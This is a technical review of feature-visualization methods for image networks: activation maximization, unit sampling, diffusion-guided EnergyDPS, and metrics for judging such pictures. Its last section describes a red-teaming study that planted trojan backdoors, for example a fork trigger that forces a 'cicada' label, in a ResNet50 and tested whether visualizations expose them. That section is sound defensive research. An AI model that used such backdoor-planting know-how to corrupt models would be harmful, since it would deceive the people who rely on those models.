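The feature makes some natural images more likely and others less likely, with no cut-off score. With β = 1, scoring 3 points higher than another image multiplies an image's probability relative to the other by e³, or about 20. A kind of image that is a thousand times rarer than another needs a score about 6.9 points higher to appear equally often.

A diffusion model trained on ImageNet takes the place of p(x). Such a model learns to remove noise from images, and it generates a new image by starting from pure noise and removing a little at a time. EnergyDPS adds a push from the feature to each of these steps:

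1. Take the current noisy image xᵢ and let the diffusion model estimate the clean image behind it, x̂₀.
2. Compute the usual next image, which mixes xᵢ, x̂₀ and some fresh noise. Call it x′.
3. Pass x̂₀ through DINOv3 and compute how the feature's score changes with xᵢ.
4. Add this gradient, so that xᵢ₋₁ = x′ + ζᵢβ ∂s(x̂₀)/∂xᵢ, where ζᵢ is a step size.

The score uses the clean estimate because activations on heavy noise would be a poor guide to how the feature responds to photographs. The gradient has to reach the noisy image, so it also passes back through the diffusion model.

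These steps only approximate the formula for q(x). Exact sampling would need a correction for how the favoured distribution looks at every noise level, which is not known in advance and differs for each feature. EnergyDPS also switches off the push whenever the score passes a set cap. It is therefore a principled way to get varied images, but the proportions among its samples are not reliable probabilities.

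The samples are also not typical of the feature's usual activity. For one feature, images generated without guidance had an average score of about 0.001, while the guided ones reached 16. On a standard measure of the difference between two sets of images, the distance between guided and unguided images rose from 30 at a score of 6 to 65 at a score of 16, whereas two unguided sets differed by only 0.3. The 2009 procedure, by contrast, only required a unit to be on.

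### Scores at matched activation

Zhou and colleagues tuned MACO, DiffExplainer and EnergyDPS to reach about the same score as the top four photographs, so differences between the pictures cannot come from one method activating the feature more strongly. However, this tuning means that MACO no longer finds how high the activation can go, which is the purpose of activation maximization.

They then visualized 100 features, drawn at random from those with high activations, and scored the images with QualiCLIP and NRQM, two programs that rate the quality of an image without an original to compare it with. Four people and two AI models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3-flash-lite, also rated the images. Each rater saw a grid of four images of one feature, without the name of the method, then described what the images had in common and scored how clearly they showed it. A score of 1 means no shared concept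 is really visible, and 4 means it is very clear.

| Method | Average activation | QualiCLIP | NRQM | People | GPT-5.4 | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACO | 16.51 | 0.42 | 4.49 | 1.92 | 2.09 | 2.57 |
| DiffExplainer | 15.34 | 0.33 | 6.75 | 1.95 | 2.14 | 1.90 |
| EnergyDPS | 16.20 | 0.58 | 6.78 | 2.92 | 2.90 | 3.09 |

EnergyDPS has the best result in every quality column, but its lead over DiffExplainer on NRQM is negligible. More importantly, the two scoring programs don't take the feature into account. They give better scores to images that look natural and well made, which is what a diffusion model trained on photographs produces, so a sharp photograph of something irrelevant would also score well.

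One of the team's own tests illustrates the problem. When they replaced the ImageNet diffusion model with one trained only on faces, QualiCLIP fell to 0.48 and NRQM to 6.74. The team interprets the drop as a warning that a narrow image model distorts the pictures. But both scores are still higher than MACO's, even though a model trained only on faces must depict 100 assorted features poorly.

### What the blind ratings add

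The ratings are better evidence because they measure whether a person can see a common concept. All six raters gave EnergyDPS the highest average, but its lead varied a great deal. One person gave it an average of 2.90 and MACO 2.77, while another gave it 3.57 and MACO 1.02, so that person put nearly every MACO grid at the bottom of the scale. The average lead over MACO is 0.86 points if the four people are weighted equally, and 0.30 if that person is left out.

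The published averages of people's ratings also differ slightly from the individual results. Weighting the four results equally gives 2.88 for EnergyDPS, 2.02 for MACO and 1.79 for DiffExplainer. EnergyDPS is still clearly ahead, but MACO now ranks above DiffExplainer, reversing their published order, so it is unclear from the ratings which of those two is better.

The team also measured how much the raters' descriptions of the same feature differed in meaning. The descriptions varied least for EnergyDPS (0.251), followed by DiffExplainer (0.264) and MACO (0.292). Raters can agree and still be wrong about the feature. For example, DiffExplainer's descriptions varied less than MACO's, but Zhou and colleagues found that its pictures often showed something different from the top photographs and from MACO's and EnergyDPS's pictures. Nobody checked the descriptions against the features' responses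 to new images.

In another experiment, the team guided EnergyDPS with both a feature and a text prompt describing a shark, and gradually strengthened the prompt. The content of the images changed markedly while the feature's activation stayed between about 16 and 18. Matching activations therefore makes a comparison fairer, but it doesn't guarantee that viewers will learn the same thing from the images.

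Neither the quality scores nor the ratings cover dataset search. Photographs would probably do well on both, so it remains unknown whether people learn more from the generated images than from four real ones. The team calls dataset search prohibitively slow, at 4,252 seconds for one feature against 96 for an EnergyDPS image and 48 for MACO. But one pass through the dataset can record the activations of all the features, so a search for 100 features would take about 43 seconds each.

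The comparison also doesn't include a linear combination or any other picture of the connections from earlier layers, so it gives some information about strong inputs but none about those connections.

For a feature related to tennis, EnergyDPS images with low scores showed green surfaces and white lines, like a court. As the score rose, a tennis ball appeared and the surroundings became more variable. This resembles the difference in the 2009 results between whole digits from sampling and fragments from activation maximization, except that EnergyDPS alone produced both kinds of picture. It is only one feature, which the team chose as an illustration.

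### Comparing methods inside an image generator

*Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (Szokalski and Modrzejewski, 2026) compares activation maximization, dataset examples and steering on one layer of Stable Diffusion 1.5. Steering, which forces a feature on while the model generates an image, resembles unit sampling. But in an RBM, the same weights excite a unit and determine how it shapes the image, whereas a feature in Stable Diffusion can affect later layers in ways that don't resemble what excites it.

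The most striking case is a feature for diagonal composition. Activation maximization produced images of coloured strokes running from the top left to the bottom right, for every random seed and stage of the generation process the team used. The dataset examples shared no object or texture, but all had a diagonal arrangement, which is easy to overlook without the optimized images. Steering produced grey-beige images with no consistent diagonal. For a second feature, the optimized images and the dataset examples both showed human figures, while steering again produced mostly uniform images, this time grey-blue.

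However, the methods were not independent. Every search started from a steered image, because searches from random noise produced only more noise. The team also chose its settings by eye. For one feature, stronger random shifts and other penalties turned a muddy texture into something like cables, which also appeared in the dataset examples. The team suggests that these settings helped the search escape a poor peak, which may be true. But when researchers prefer settings that give recognisable pictures, a match with the dataset examples is weaker evidence that the picture is right.

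How informative steering appears also depends on its strength. Most features had no visible effect at low strengths, and the team chose 500 as a compromise. At 1,000, one feature produced a clear image of flowers. Steering may have looked uninformative partly because the team tuned it to give the search a vague starting image.

Both this study and the DINOv3 one found that sparse features gave clearer pictures than single units of the same layer. GPT-5.4 rated EnergyDPS pictures of 100 random transcoder features 2.90 out of 4 on average, against 2.24 for 100 random neurons. It scored 74% of the features and only 28% of the neurons above 2.5. In Stable Diffusion, the optimized image for one ordinary channel mixed eyes, noses, paws and feathers, and the channel's dataset examples were all animals. Szokalski and Modrzejewski take the mixture as a sign that the channel represents several things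 at once. But the channel might respond to animals in general, in which case the image would be accurate.

Comparison by example is still common. In *Structured Visual Landscape*, Zhao and Wang (2026) compared their diffusion-based generator with another on two units, one from each of two image networks, using the photographs that most activated each unit as a reference. For one unit, the photographs showed insects on green plants, and their method matched this better and activated the unit more strongly. For the other, their images again produced higher activations, but even the photographs did not make clear what the unit responded to. Without a clear concept to match, the higher activations show that their method activates the unit more strongly, but not that its images are more accurate.

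## When must the three methods agree, and what makes them differ?

For a first-layer unit, activation maximization and the linear combination method must agree, because the unit's filter is also the input that activates it most. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) reports that the optimized inputs for the first layer of a convolutional network are nearly the same as the filters.

Above the first layer, whether the three methods agree depends on two conditions. Erhan and colleagues showed that activation maximization follows the linear combination as long as the first-layer units are far from saturation, and that it gives the same picture as unit sampling if the samples are nearly identical. The same mathematics shows how the pictures differ when these conditions fail.

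### The gradient and the sum of filters

Take a second-layer unit with weights vₖ to first-layer units whose filters are wₖ. Leaving out the biases, its activation is

a(x) = Σₖ vₖsₖ, where sₖ = sigmoid(wₖ·x).

The slope of the sigmoid is s(1 − s), so the chain rule gives

∂a/∂x = Σₖ vₖ sₖ(1 − sₖ) wₖ.

In matrix form, the gradient is v′ diag(s(1 − s)) W, where the rows of W are the filters. The linear combination is v′W, or Σₖ vₖwₖ. They differ only by the factor sₖ(1 − sₖ), which is 0.25 when wₖ·x = 0, about 0.20 when wₖ·x = 1, 0.10 when wₖ·x = 2 and 0.02 when wₖ·x = 4. If every wₖ·x is close to zero, the gradient is about a quarter of the linear combination.

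Strictly, the factors need only be equal, so they can all be small. In the sparse network of Lee and colleagues, a typical first-layer unit is on with a probability of about 0.02, so its factor is also about 0.02. While all the units are in that state, the gradient is small but still points roughly along the linear combination. Once the search raises the probabilities of a few units to nearly one half, their factors are about 13 times as large as the others, and their filters dominate the next steps.

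The same formula describes the final image, because the search ends where the gradient points in the same direction as the image, so x* is proportional to Σₖ vₖ sₖ(1 − sₖ) wₖ. Activation maximization therefore also represents a second-layer unit as a sum of first-layer filters, but it multiplies each connection weight vₖ by sₖ(1 − sₖ), the slope of the corresponding first-layer unit at x*. Filters with strong connections lose some of their advantage, because the search pushes their units furthest into saturation. An inhibitory unit that is off has a slope near zero, so its filter almost disappears from the sum. This removes the misleading black bar that appears in a linear combination when a white bar inhibits the second-layer unit.

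The size of these corrections depends on ρ, the norm of the image. When ρ is very small, the two pictures coincide, apart from the effect of the biases. But Erhan and colleagues set ρ to the average norm of the dataset, which may be large enough to saturate many units.

### When the samples are nearly identical

The link to unit sampling starts from an extreme case. Suppose that every image sampled with the unit on is the same image, x⁺. The mean of the samples is then also x⁺. Bayes' rule says that

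P(on | x) = p(x | on) P(on)/p(x),

where p(x) is the probability that the model generates x, and P(on) is the overall probability that the unit is on. Since p(x | on) is zero for every image except x⁺, P(on | x) is zero there too. The image most likely to turn the unit on is therefore x⁺, and it also has the highest activation, because the sigmoid is an increasing function.

No real unit meets this condition exactly, since a sigmoid is above zero for every input. Erhan and colleagues say more loosely that the two methods should give very similar results if p(x | on) concentrates "sufficiently" compared to p(x). A simple case shows how much is sufficient. Suppose that along some direction in image space, the model's images follow a bell curve around 0 with standard deviation τ, and the images with the unit on follow a narrower one around μ with standard deviation s. Setting the derivative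 of log[p(x | on)/p(x)] to zero gives

x* = μ/(1 − s²/τ²).

If s is a tenth of τ, the maximizing input is only 1% farther from 0 than the sample mean. If s is half of τ, it is 33% farther, and if s is 0.9τ, it is more than five times as far from 0 as the mean. When s equals τ, there is no maximum, and the unit's activation keeps rising with contrast, as a linear unit's does.

The exaggeration from activation maximization is greatest in directions where turning the unit on hardly narrows the range of images. The method can therefore make a feature prominent even though that feature is only slightly stronger in the samples. Exaggerating every direction equally would change only the contrast, which the fixed norm sets anyway.

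Above the first layer the agreement is looser still, because the upward pass is only approximate.

### Dividing out how common an input is

P(on) is the same for every image, so Bayes' rule shows that activation maximization ranks images by the ratio

p(x | on)/p(x).

Unit sampling draws images in proportion to p(x | on), so common images make up more of the samples. Activation maximization removes this effect by dividing by how common each image is.

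This makes a difference even for a first-layer unit. Suppose the images follow a multidimensional bell curve with covariance matrix C, which records how strongly each pair of pixels varies together. The mean of the images with the unit on is shifted from the average image in the direction Cw, whereas activation maximization returns w. For example, take a unit that reads one pixel and ignores its neighbour, so that w = (1, 0). If the two pixels have equal variance and a correlation of 0.9, Cw is proportional to (1, 0.9). The neighbour's mean value therefore shifts 90% as much as that of the pixel the unit reads, although the neighbour has no influence on the unit.

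Whitening an image dataset removes most of the correlation between pixels, so Cw then points roughly along w. The natural patches in the 2009 comparison were already whitened, but the digits were not. In digits, a stroke at the top makes certain strokes elsewhere more likely, which is probably one reason the sample means looked like whole digits.

### A unit with two inputs

An invented unit with only two inputs makes it possible to compare the methods in numbers. Let x₁ be the contrast of a bar in the image and x₂ the contrast of a ring. The first-layer filters are (1, 0) for the bar and (0, 1) for the ring, and the second-layer unit has weights of 2 and 1 to them:

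a = 2 sigmoid(x₁) + sigmoid(x₂).

The linear combination is (2, 1), with the bar twice as strong as the ring. It points 27° away from the bar axis.

Activation maximization at a fixed norm ends where the image is parallel to the gradient:

x₂/x₁ = σ′(x₂)/[2σ′(x₁)],

where σ′ is the slope of the sigmoid. At a norm of 0.5, both slopes are close to 0.25 and the solution also lies at 27°. At a norm of 6, the solution is about (4.52, 3.95). The slopes there are 0.0107 for the bar and 0.0186 for the ring, and 0.0186/0.0214 is 0.87, the tangent of 41°. The bar detector has saturated more, so some of the contrast is better spent on the ring. At still larger norms, the angle approaches 45°, and the weights of 2 and 1 no longer affect the picture.

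These pictures activate the unit almost equally. When scaled up to a norm of 6, the linear combination gives an activation of 2.93, compared with a maximum of 2.96.

For unit sampling we also need to know how common each kind of image is. Suppose 90% contain only the bar, at (6, 0), and 10% contain both shapes, at (4.24, 4.24). Let the unit have a bias of −2.7, so it is on with probability sigmoid(a − 2.7).

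- For the bar alone, a is 2.50 and the unit is on 45% of the time.
- For both shapes, a is 2.96 and the unit is on 56% of the time.

Multiplying by the frequencies gives 0.9 × 0.449 = 0.404 and 0.1 × 0.564 = 0.056. Images of the bar alone therefore make up 88% of the samples, and the mean sample is (5.78, 0.52), which points at 5°.

| Picture of the unit | Angle from the bar axis |
|---|---|
| Linear combination | 27° |
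| Activation maximization, norm 0.5 | 27° |
| Activation maximization, norm 6 | 41° |
| Strongest image in the dataset | 45° |
| Mean sample with the unit on | 5° |

The ratio p(x | on)/p(x) is 0.88/0.90, or 0.98, for the bar alone and 0.122/0.10, or 1.22, for both shapes. The image with both shapes therefore ranks first by this ratio, although it makes up only 12% of the samples.

Subtracting the ordinary mean from the mean sample doesn't isolate the unit's own contribution. The ordinary mean is (5.82, 0.42), so the difference is about (−0.04, 0.10). It correctly shows that rings are more common when the unit is on. But because bars are weaker in the images that contain a ring, it also shows a faint negative bar, even though the bar has the larger positive weight.

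### From typical images to the strongest one

The distributions q(x) ∝ p(x) exp(βa(x)), which Zhou and colleagues use to visualise features, connect the two methods. At β = 0, q is p, the ordinary distribution of images. As β grows, probability concentrates on the images with the highest activation a(x). The average activation under q never falls as β grows, because its derivative with respect to β is the variance of the activation under q, which is never negative.

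In the bar-and-ring example, the distribution changes as follows:

| β | Share of images with both shapes | Angle of the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 4° |
| 1 | 15% | 6° |
| 5 | 53% | 24° |
| 10 | 92% | 42° |
| 20 | 99.9% | 45° |

The mean at β = 10 is close to the 41° of activation maximization only by coincidence, because it blends two images. The path ends at the strongest image in the dataset, at 45°. Zhou and colleagues prove that, for any finite dataset, only the images with the highest score remain as β grows without limit. The path could reach the 41° image only if p(x) gave some probability to images outside the dataset, as a generative model does.

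Unit sampling lies near the beginning of this path. For a first-layer unit of a restricted Boltzmann machine, the odds of "on" against "off" are exactly exp(a), so

p(x | on) ∝ p(x | off) exp(a(x)).

The distribution of images with the unit on is therefore the distribution with the unit off, reweighted by exp(a), which corresponds to β = 1. If we start from all images instead, the weight is sigmoid(a), which changes more slowly than exp(a). This is why 12% of images had both shapes under unit sampling, between the 10% at β = 0 and the 15% at β = 1.

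Images produced by unit sampling may excite the unit surprisingly little. Suppose a first-layer unit's activation over all images follows a bell curve with mean −4 and standard deviation 2. Reweighting the images by exp(βa), where a is the activation, shifts the mean by β times the variance, so the mean becomes 0 at β = 1 and 8 at β = 3. Unit sampling reweights less than β = 1 does, so the average activation of its samples stays below 0. An image with that activation has less than a 50% chance of turning the unit on when passed back through the network.

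If higher activations are increasingly rare, a strict cut-off on the activation also tends to select images that only just pass it. Zhou and colleagues prove that reweighting by exp(βa) reduces this crowding near the cut-off.

### Why the most probable image can be untypical

Multiplying by p(x) restores information about how common each image is, but finding the peak of the resulting distribution still differs from sampling from it. In high dimensions, the single most probable image may look nothing like typical samples.

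If each pixel in a black-and-white image of 784 pixels, the size of an MNIST digit, is white with probability 0.2, independently of the rest, then the most probable image is completely black, because each pixel is more likely to be black than white. This image is about 10⁹⁴ times as probable as any particular image with 157 white pixels. But there are about 10¹⁶⁹ images with 157 white pixels and only one black image, so in practice a sample will have roughly 157 white pixels. The mean of the same distribution is a uniform dark grey.

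A standard Gaussian in D dimensions likewise has its peak at the centre but most of its probability near a distance of √D from it (*Perfect density models cannot guarantee anomaly detection*, 2020). With 784 dimensions, that distance is 28. By a bound in Zhou and colleagues' paper, exp(−9D/64), the chance that a random draw lands within half that distance is less than 1 in 10⁴⁷. More generally, random draws in high dimensions are unlikely to resemble the mode (*Bayesian inference*, 2024).

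Learned models of real images show a similar gap. In *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024) looked for the images to which diffusion models assign the highest density. They sampled as usual down to a chosen noise level, then left out the random noise that the sampler normally adds. The results were blank images when they made this change at a high noise level, cartoon-like drawings at a moderate level, and blurry pictures at a low level. The training data contained no cartoons. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, they compared these images with 512 ordinary samples at each noise level, and no ordinary sample had a higher density.

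Blurring photographs of faces always raised their density too, and stronger blurring raised it more. The model's density also had a 97% correlation with how far an image could be compressed, but that test included heavily blurred images, which probably account for much of the correlation. The team's method finds the exact peak only for Gaussian data, so even denser images may exist. Still, the results suggest that a search which relies heavily on an accurate image model would tend towards simple images, and that a lack of detail in its pictures does not necessarily come from the unit.

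### What a regularizer assumes about images

A penalty in activation maximization acts like an assumption about p(x). Maximizing a(x) − λR(x) gives the peak of

π(x) ∝ exp(−λR(x)) exp(a(x)),

so the penalty works as if images occurred with probability proportional to exp(−λR(x)). If we keep exp(−R(x)) as the assumed distribution of images, the same picture is the peak of exp(−R(x)) exp(βa(x)) with β = 1/λ. Doubling the penalty is therefore the same as halving β.

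The penalty R(x) = ‖x‖² corresponds to a Gaussian prior, whose peak is a plain grey picture if zero stands for grey. The search departs from grey only where this raises the activation by more than it raises the penalty. This fits the observation by Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017), in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, that such pictures are mostly grey with a few edges and patches of colour. The 2009 search fixes the norm, which amounts to assuming that all images with that norm are equally likely and all others are impossible. Nguyen and colleagues note in their 2019 survey that searching with no penalty or constraint amounts to assuming that every image, including static, is equally likely.

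Activation maximization can replace its penalty with a learned image model, which Montavon and colleagues call an expert. It then maximizes log P(on | x) + log p(x), which means looking for the peak of p(x | on), as the plug-and-play sampler does when its noise is turned off. Unit sampling draws from the same distribution, so the only remaining difference between the two methods is that between a peak and a typical sample.

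The choice of target also matters more here than in a search without a prior. The gradient of log P(on | x) is (1 − sigmoid(a)) ∂a/∂x. At a = 5, the first factor is less than 0.01, so the prior largely determines the updates once the unit is almost certainly on. If the target is a(x) + log p(x) instead, the activation term contributes the full ∂a/∂x however high the activation is.

According to Montavon and colleagues, how closely the expert should fit the data depends on the purpose. If the expert is too crude, the search may end at an image far from any real data. If it overfits, the search mostly maximizes the expert, which can hide faults in the network. They recommend erring towards a crude expert when checking a model for faults, and avoiding one when trying to learn about a concept that the model already predicts correctly. On MNIST digits, they compared a simple penalty, a restricted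 Boltzmann machine as the expert, and a search through a generator's codes. The classifier assigned full probability to the class in all three cases, but only the expert and the generator gave sharp, realistic digits.

Searching through codes changes the assumption about images again. Montavon and colleagues warn that a highly probable code may not produce an image in a region of high density. For example, a generator may spread one group of codes over ten times as much image space as another group of the same size. If both groups are equally probable, the density of images from the first is a tenth as high. The peak of p(x | on) can therefore move when the search switches from pixels to codes. The ratio p(x | on)/p(x) stays the same, because the stretching divides both densities by the same amount.

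## By what criteria can one visualization be judged better than another?

Erhan and colleagues compared their three methods by eye because they had no objective measure. Researchers have since proposed several, but none has become standard. Görgün, Schiele and Fischer write in *VITAL* (2025) that the field still lacks exhaustive benchmarks and clearly defined metrics. Szokalski and Modrzejewski also judged their 2026 pictures by eye, because human interpretability has no accepted metric.

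### Activation and specificity

The most direct measure is how strongly a visualization activates the unit. Units have different normal ranges, so this value means little unless it is compared with the unit's activations on real images. The measure favours activation maximization over unit sampling because activation maximization directly optimizes it.

A picture can reach a very high activation and still explain little. Szokalski and Modrzejewski's search raised two ordinary channels of Stable Diffusion to activations of 14.3 and 11.7, compared with normal ranges of 3–5 and 2.5–3.5. Pictures of the first channel mixed parts of animals. Pictures of the second showed butterfly shapes at one stage of the generation process and noise at two others.

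With regularizers, the search may not even find images that activate a unit as strongly as real ones do. Görgün and colleagues generated pictures for 90 hidden units in ResNet50 and compared them with the 50 photographs that activated each unit most. They measured the area under the curve (AUC), here the chance that a random generated picture activates its unit more than a random photograph from the 50. The average was 0.31 for the Fourier method and 0.26 for MACO, so the photographs usually activated the units more. The team's own method, VITAL, reached 0.56. It adjusts an image until the network's internal responses are distributed like its responses to real image crops that strongly excite the unit. These scores depend heavily on the choice of photographs, and all three methods would probably have scored much higher against random ones.

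A picture should also excite its own unit more than it excites other units. The 2009 work checked this by tabulating every unit's response to every pattern. For a classifier's output units, the check is whether the network assigns the picture to the intended class. This check favours methods that maximize the class probability. A failure shows that the picture contains things that excite other units. For example, ResNet50 gave one MACO picture of a Maltese dog a 41% probability of being a silky terrier and 20% of being a coral reef.

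Passing this check proves much less, because images that look like noise can pass. Görgün and colleagues also tested Plug-In Inversion, an earlier method for picturing classes, on the ConvNeXt network. The network assigned every picture to the right class, but CLIP, a separate model that matches images with text, recognised the class in only 2% of them.

### Agreement between random starts

If a picture changes whenever the search starts from different noise, it partly reflects the noise. Researchers can test for this by repeating the search from new noise and comparing the results by eye or with a perceptual distance. *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (2026) describes two such distances. LPIPS mainly reflects colour and texture, while DreamSim also captures layout, pose and content.

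Strong constraints make it easier for visualizations to agree. If every search starts from the same average photograph, the results may look alike whatever the unit has learned. Szokalski and Modrzejewski found a related problem when they steered one channel weakly and got a house-like shape. Unrelated channels produced the same shape with the same random seed, so it was not evidence of what the channel had learned, though it had looked meaningful. A good visualization should therefore change with the unit but stay similar across seeds.

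Agreement is also the wrong goal for a unit with several preferred patterns. For such a unit, one can measure variety with the Vendi Score, which estimates how many distinct images a set contains. It takes the table of similarities between all pairs of n images, divides it by n, finds the eigenvalues λᵢ and computes

exp(−Σᵢ λᵢ log λᵢ).

Four images that form two identical pairs score 2, and four completely different images score 4. The score tends to be higher for sampling and for searches with a diversity term, but it also rises when the images differ only in backgrounds that don't affect the unit.

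### Resemblance to real images

Fel and colleagues proposed three scores along with MACO, and described the scores as the first attempt to evaluate feature visualizations systematically. Two of the scores measure resemblance to real images.

The plausibility score is the distance from a picture to the nearest real image of the same class, measured in the network's intermediate layers. The Fréchet inception distance, or FID, compares whole sets of images. It runs both sets through Inception v3, an image classifier, and records the mean m and covariance C of the resulting features. The distance is

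FID = ‖m₁ − m₂‖² + Tr(C₁ + C₂ − 2(C₁C₂)^½),

where Tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. With only one feature, this is the squared difference of the means plus the squared difference of the standard deviations. Suppose that the feature has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2 in real images. A set of identical pictures, all with the value 5, has an FID of 4. A varied set with a mean of 6 and the correct spread has an FID of 1. FID therefore penalises a method that always returns the same prototype, even if the prototype is right.

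Fel and colleagues used each of three networks to make 500 pictures, each for one ImageNet class. They compared MACO with the Fourier method and a direct search over pixels. Lower is better for both scores.

| Score | Method | FlexiViT | ViT | ResNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausibility | MACO | 1473 | 1097 | 1248 |
| Plausibility | Fourier | 1815 | 1817 | 1837 |
| Plausibility | Pixel search | 1866 | 1920 | 1933 |
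| FID | MACO | 230.7 | 241.7 | 312.7 |
| FID | Fourier | 250.3 | 257.8 | 318.2 |
| FID | Pixel search | 247.1 | 268.6 | 346.4 |

MACO has the best score in every column, but the size of its lead depends on the measure. Compared with the Fourier method, it lowers the plausibility distance by 19% to 40% and FID by only 2% to 8%. On FlexiViT, the ranking of the other two methods also reverses between plausibility distance and FID.

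The team excluded methods with a learned image model because such a model forces the pictures to look like natural images, which would inevitably lower their FID, whatever the network under study had learned. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) repeats the three scores with the same restriction. The exclusion is sensible, but the same objection applies, less strongly, to MACO, which takes the strength of every frequency from real photographs.

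VITAL has a larger built-in advantage on FID because it matches the network's responses to real images, and FID compares such responses. Görgün and colleagues acknowledge that FID is in line with their objective. They also computed FID with features from different networks, and the choice of network sometimes changed the ranking. For pictures made with DenseNet121, another image classifier, the rival method DeepInversion beat VITAL by 0.20 to 0.27 when FID was computed with DenseNet121's features. With ResNet50's features, VITAL won by 79 to 93.

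*Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* cites a 2023 finding by Stein and colleagues that Inception features align poorly with human judgments of modern image generators. *Learning a Maximum Entropy Model for Visual Textures using Diffusion* (2026) points out that the underlying network learned to recognise objects and is closely tied to ImageNet's categories. That makes FID a doubtful measure for hidden units that respond to textures. The same paper notes that no general method exists for evaluating both the quality and diversity of generated images.

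### Recognition by other networks

Fel and colleagues' third score, transferability, is the share of pictures that other classifiers assign to the intended class. They tested six classifiers, including MobileNet, VGG16 and DenseNet. Averaged over the six, the scores were:

| Network used to make the pictures | MACO | Fourier |
|---|---|---|
| FlexiViT | 81% | 40% |
| ViT | 64% | 40% |
| ResNetV2 | 91% | 38% |

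The main strength of this test is that it often rejects noise that exploits a peculiarity of one network. However, it favours pictures of what all networks have in common. If one network has wrongly learned to associate forks with cicadas, an accurate picture of its "cicada" unit might contain a fork, and no other classifier would label that picture a cicada. An ordinary photograph of a cicada would pass easily without revealing the fault.

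Görgün and colleagues obtained much lower scores for MACO. ResNet50 recognised only 29% of the MACO pictures made with ResNet50 itself. The studies used different networks and picture sizes, so the results do not directly contradict each other. But the large gap suggests that a baseline's score may depend as much on its settings as on the method.

### When the criteria conflict

Fel and colleagues measured the trade-off between activation and resemblance by removing parts of their method, MACO. On FlexiViT, the full version reached an activation of 5.1, an FID of 211 and a plausibility distance of 572. Without the transparency mask (which hides unimportant areas), the random crops and the added noise, the activation rose to 11.7, but the FID worsened to 325 and the plausibility distance to 707. Removing the random transformations from the Fourier method had the same effect, raising the activation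 from 3.2 to 12.4 and the FID from 259 to 313.

The conflict is only partial, since the full version of MACO beat the full Fourier method on all three measures. But the scores are comparable only within one experiment. MACO's plausibility distance on the same network was 572 in this experiment and 1,473 in the team's main benchmark.

Görgün and colleagues' results for ResNet50 show other conflicts. DeepInversion optimises the class output and also matches feature statistics.

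| Pictures | ResNet50 recognises the class | FID | CLIP recognises the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| MACO | 29.4% | 361 | 12.9% |
| Fourier | 21.3% | 422 | 6.7% |
| DeepInversion | 100% | 36 | 29.9% |
| VITAL | 99.9% | 59 | 66.6% |
| Photographs | – | – | 69.1% |

DeepInversion ranks first in two columns, yet CLIP recognises fewer than a third of its pictures. The scores can also conflict with how readable the pictures are to people. Görgün and colleagues found MACO pictures of 1,024 × 1,024 pixels easier to read than smaller ones, but ResNet50 recognised only 2% of the large pictures, and their FID was worse.

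Plausibility, FID and transfer scores, like the quality scores in the DINOv3 comparison, can improve when an image model adds content that has nothing to do with the unit. Static can also produce high activation. Fel and colleagues recommend using their three scores together, but all three are better for pictures that resemble ordinary images of the class, so even together they would not detect irrelevant content. Fel and colleagues also warn that an informative picture, for example of a spurious feature, may have to look unlike natural images and so may score badly.

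Adding activation as a fourth criterion helps, but irrelevant grass in the background may not lower a unit's activation. Görgün and colleagues try to remove irrelevant content by giving more weight to features that contribute to the unit's response. For the mushroom class "agaric", this left mainly the cap and spore colour. The unweighted picture also showed the stem, which people use to recognise a mushroom. The team describes this as a trade-off between human interpretability and faithfulness, meaning how well a picture reflects what the unit uses.

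Another way to judge a picture is to describe what it shows and test the description on labelled images. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) lists many metrics researchers use for this, including precision, recall and correlation. Another metric is intersection over union, the overlap between the area where the unit is active and the area the concept occupies, divided by their combined area.

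A description can also score well for the wrong reason. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained simple classifiers to find directions in ResNet50 for 148 concepts, such as "horse" and "car". These classifiers were right 81% of the time on new images. The researchers then trained a second classifier to detect images that the first had wrongly labelled as containing the concept. None of its training images contained the concept, but it was still right 74% of the time. Much of the accuracy therefore seems to come from things that often accompany the concept.

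Activation maximization helped reveal the problem, since the picture for "car" seemed to show vegetation and road. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues propose further tests, including whether the direction responds in the area the object covers and whether it is robust to changes in the image.

### Planting a feature and looking for it

None of these measures compares a visualization with a known correct answer. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, created known answers by planting faults called trojans in a ResNet50. Each trojan links a trigger in the image to a wrong class. If people can identify the trigger from a visualization of that class, the visualization has shown them something that affects the network.

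The team planted 12 trojans by training the network for two more epochs on partly altered ImageNet data. They used four triggers of each type:

| Type | Example | Success of the four triggers on new images |
|---|---|---|
| Patch pasted into the image | A smiley emoji makes any image a "bullfrog" | 92–98% |
| Style applied to the whole image | A jaguar style makes any image a "vizsla", a dog breed | 82–100% |
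| Object that occurs naturally | A fork makes any image a "cicada" | 31–43% |

Two patches and two styles worked only on images of one class. For example, a strawberry made the network classify a red wolf as a "goose" but was not meant to affect other images. None of the natural trigger objects was an ImageNet class. The network's accuracy on normal images fell by only 2.9 percentage points.

Casper and colleagues then tested nine tools that create or find images to reveal a trigger. Four were versions of activation maximization. They searched either in the Fourier domain or through a small network that draws the image (a CPPN), and they depicted either the target class's output unit or ten hidden units that strongly affect it. Most of the other tools searched for a patch that would make the network assign other images to the target class. Two of these made the patches with an image generator.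 SNAFUE, one of two tools the team introduced, used synthetic patches to find real image patches that cause similar internal responses.

Each tool produced 100 images per trojan, and the team kept the ten that scored best on the tool's own objective. For each tool, a separate group of 100 people saw its images and tried to pick the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. A tenth group saw the images from all nine tools, for a total of 1,000 participants.

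No single tool led people to the right answer more than half the time on average. The best were the two generator-based tools, SNAFUE, and the CPPN search on the output unit. Neither the Fourier versions nor TABOR, a tool designed to recover trojans, showed convincing success. Pictures of hidden units helped less than pictures of the output unit. Casper and colleagues suggest that recognising a trigger usually involves a pattern across many units, and that hidden units also respond to many things unrelated to the trigger. No tool succeeded with the style trojans. Showing the images from all nine tools together worked best, but not by a statistically significant margin.

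*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports that the best result from 2023 was 49% correct answers. Some of those were lucky guesses. If everyone who did not recognise the trigger guessed at random among the eight options, only about 42% recognised it.

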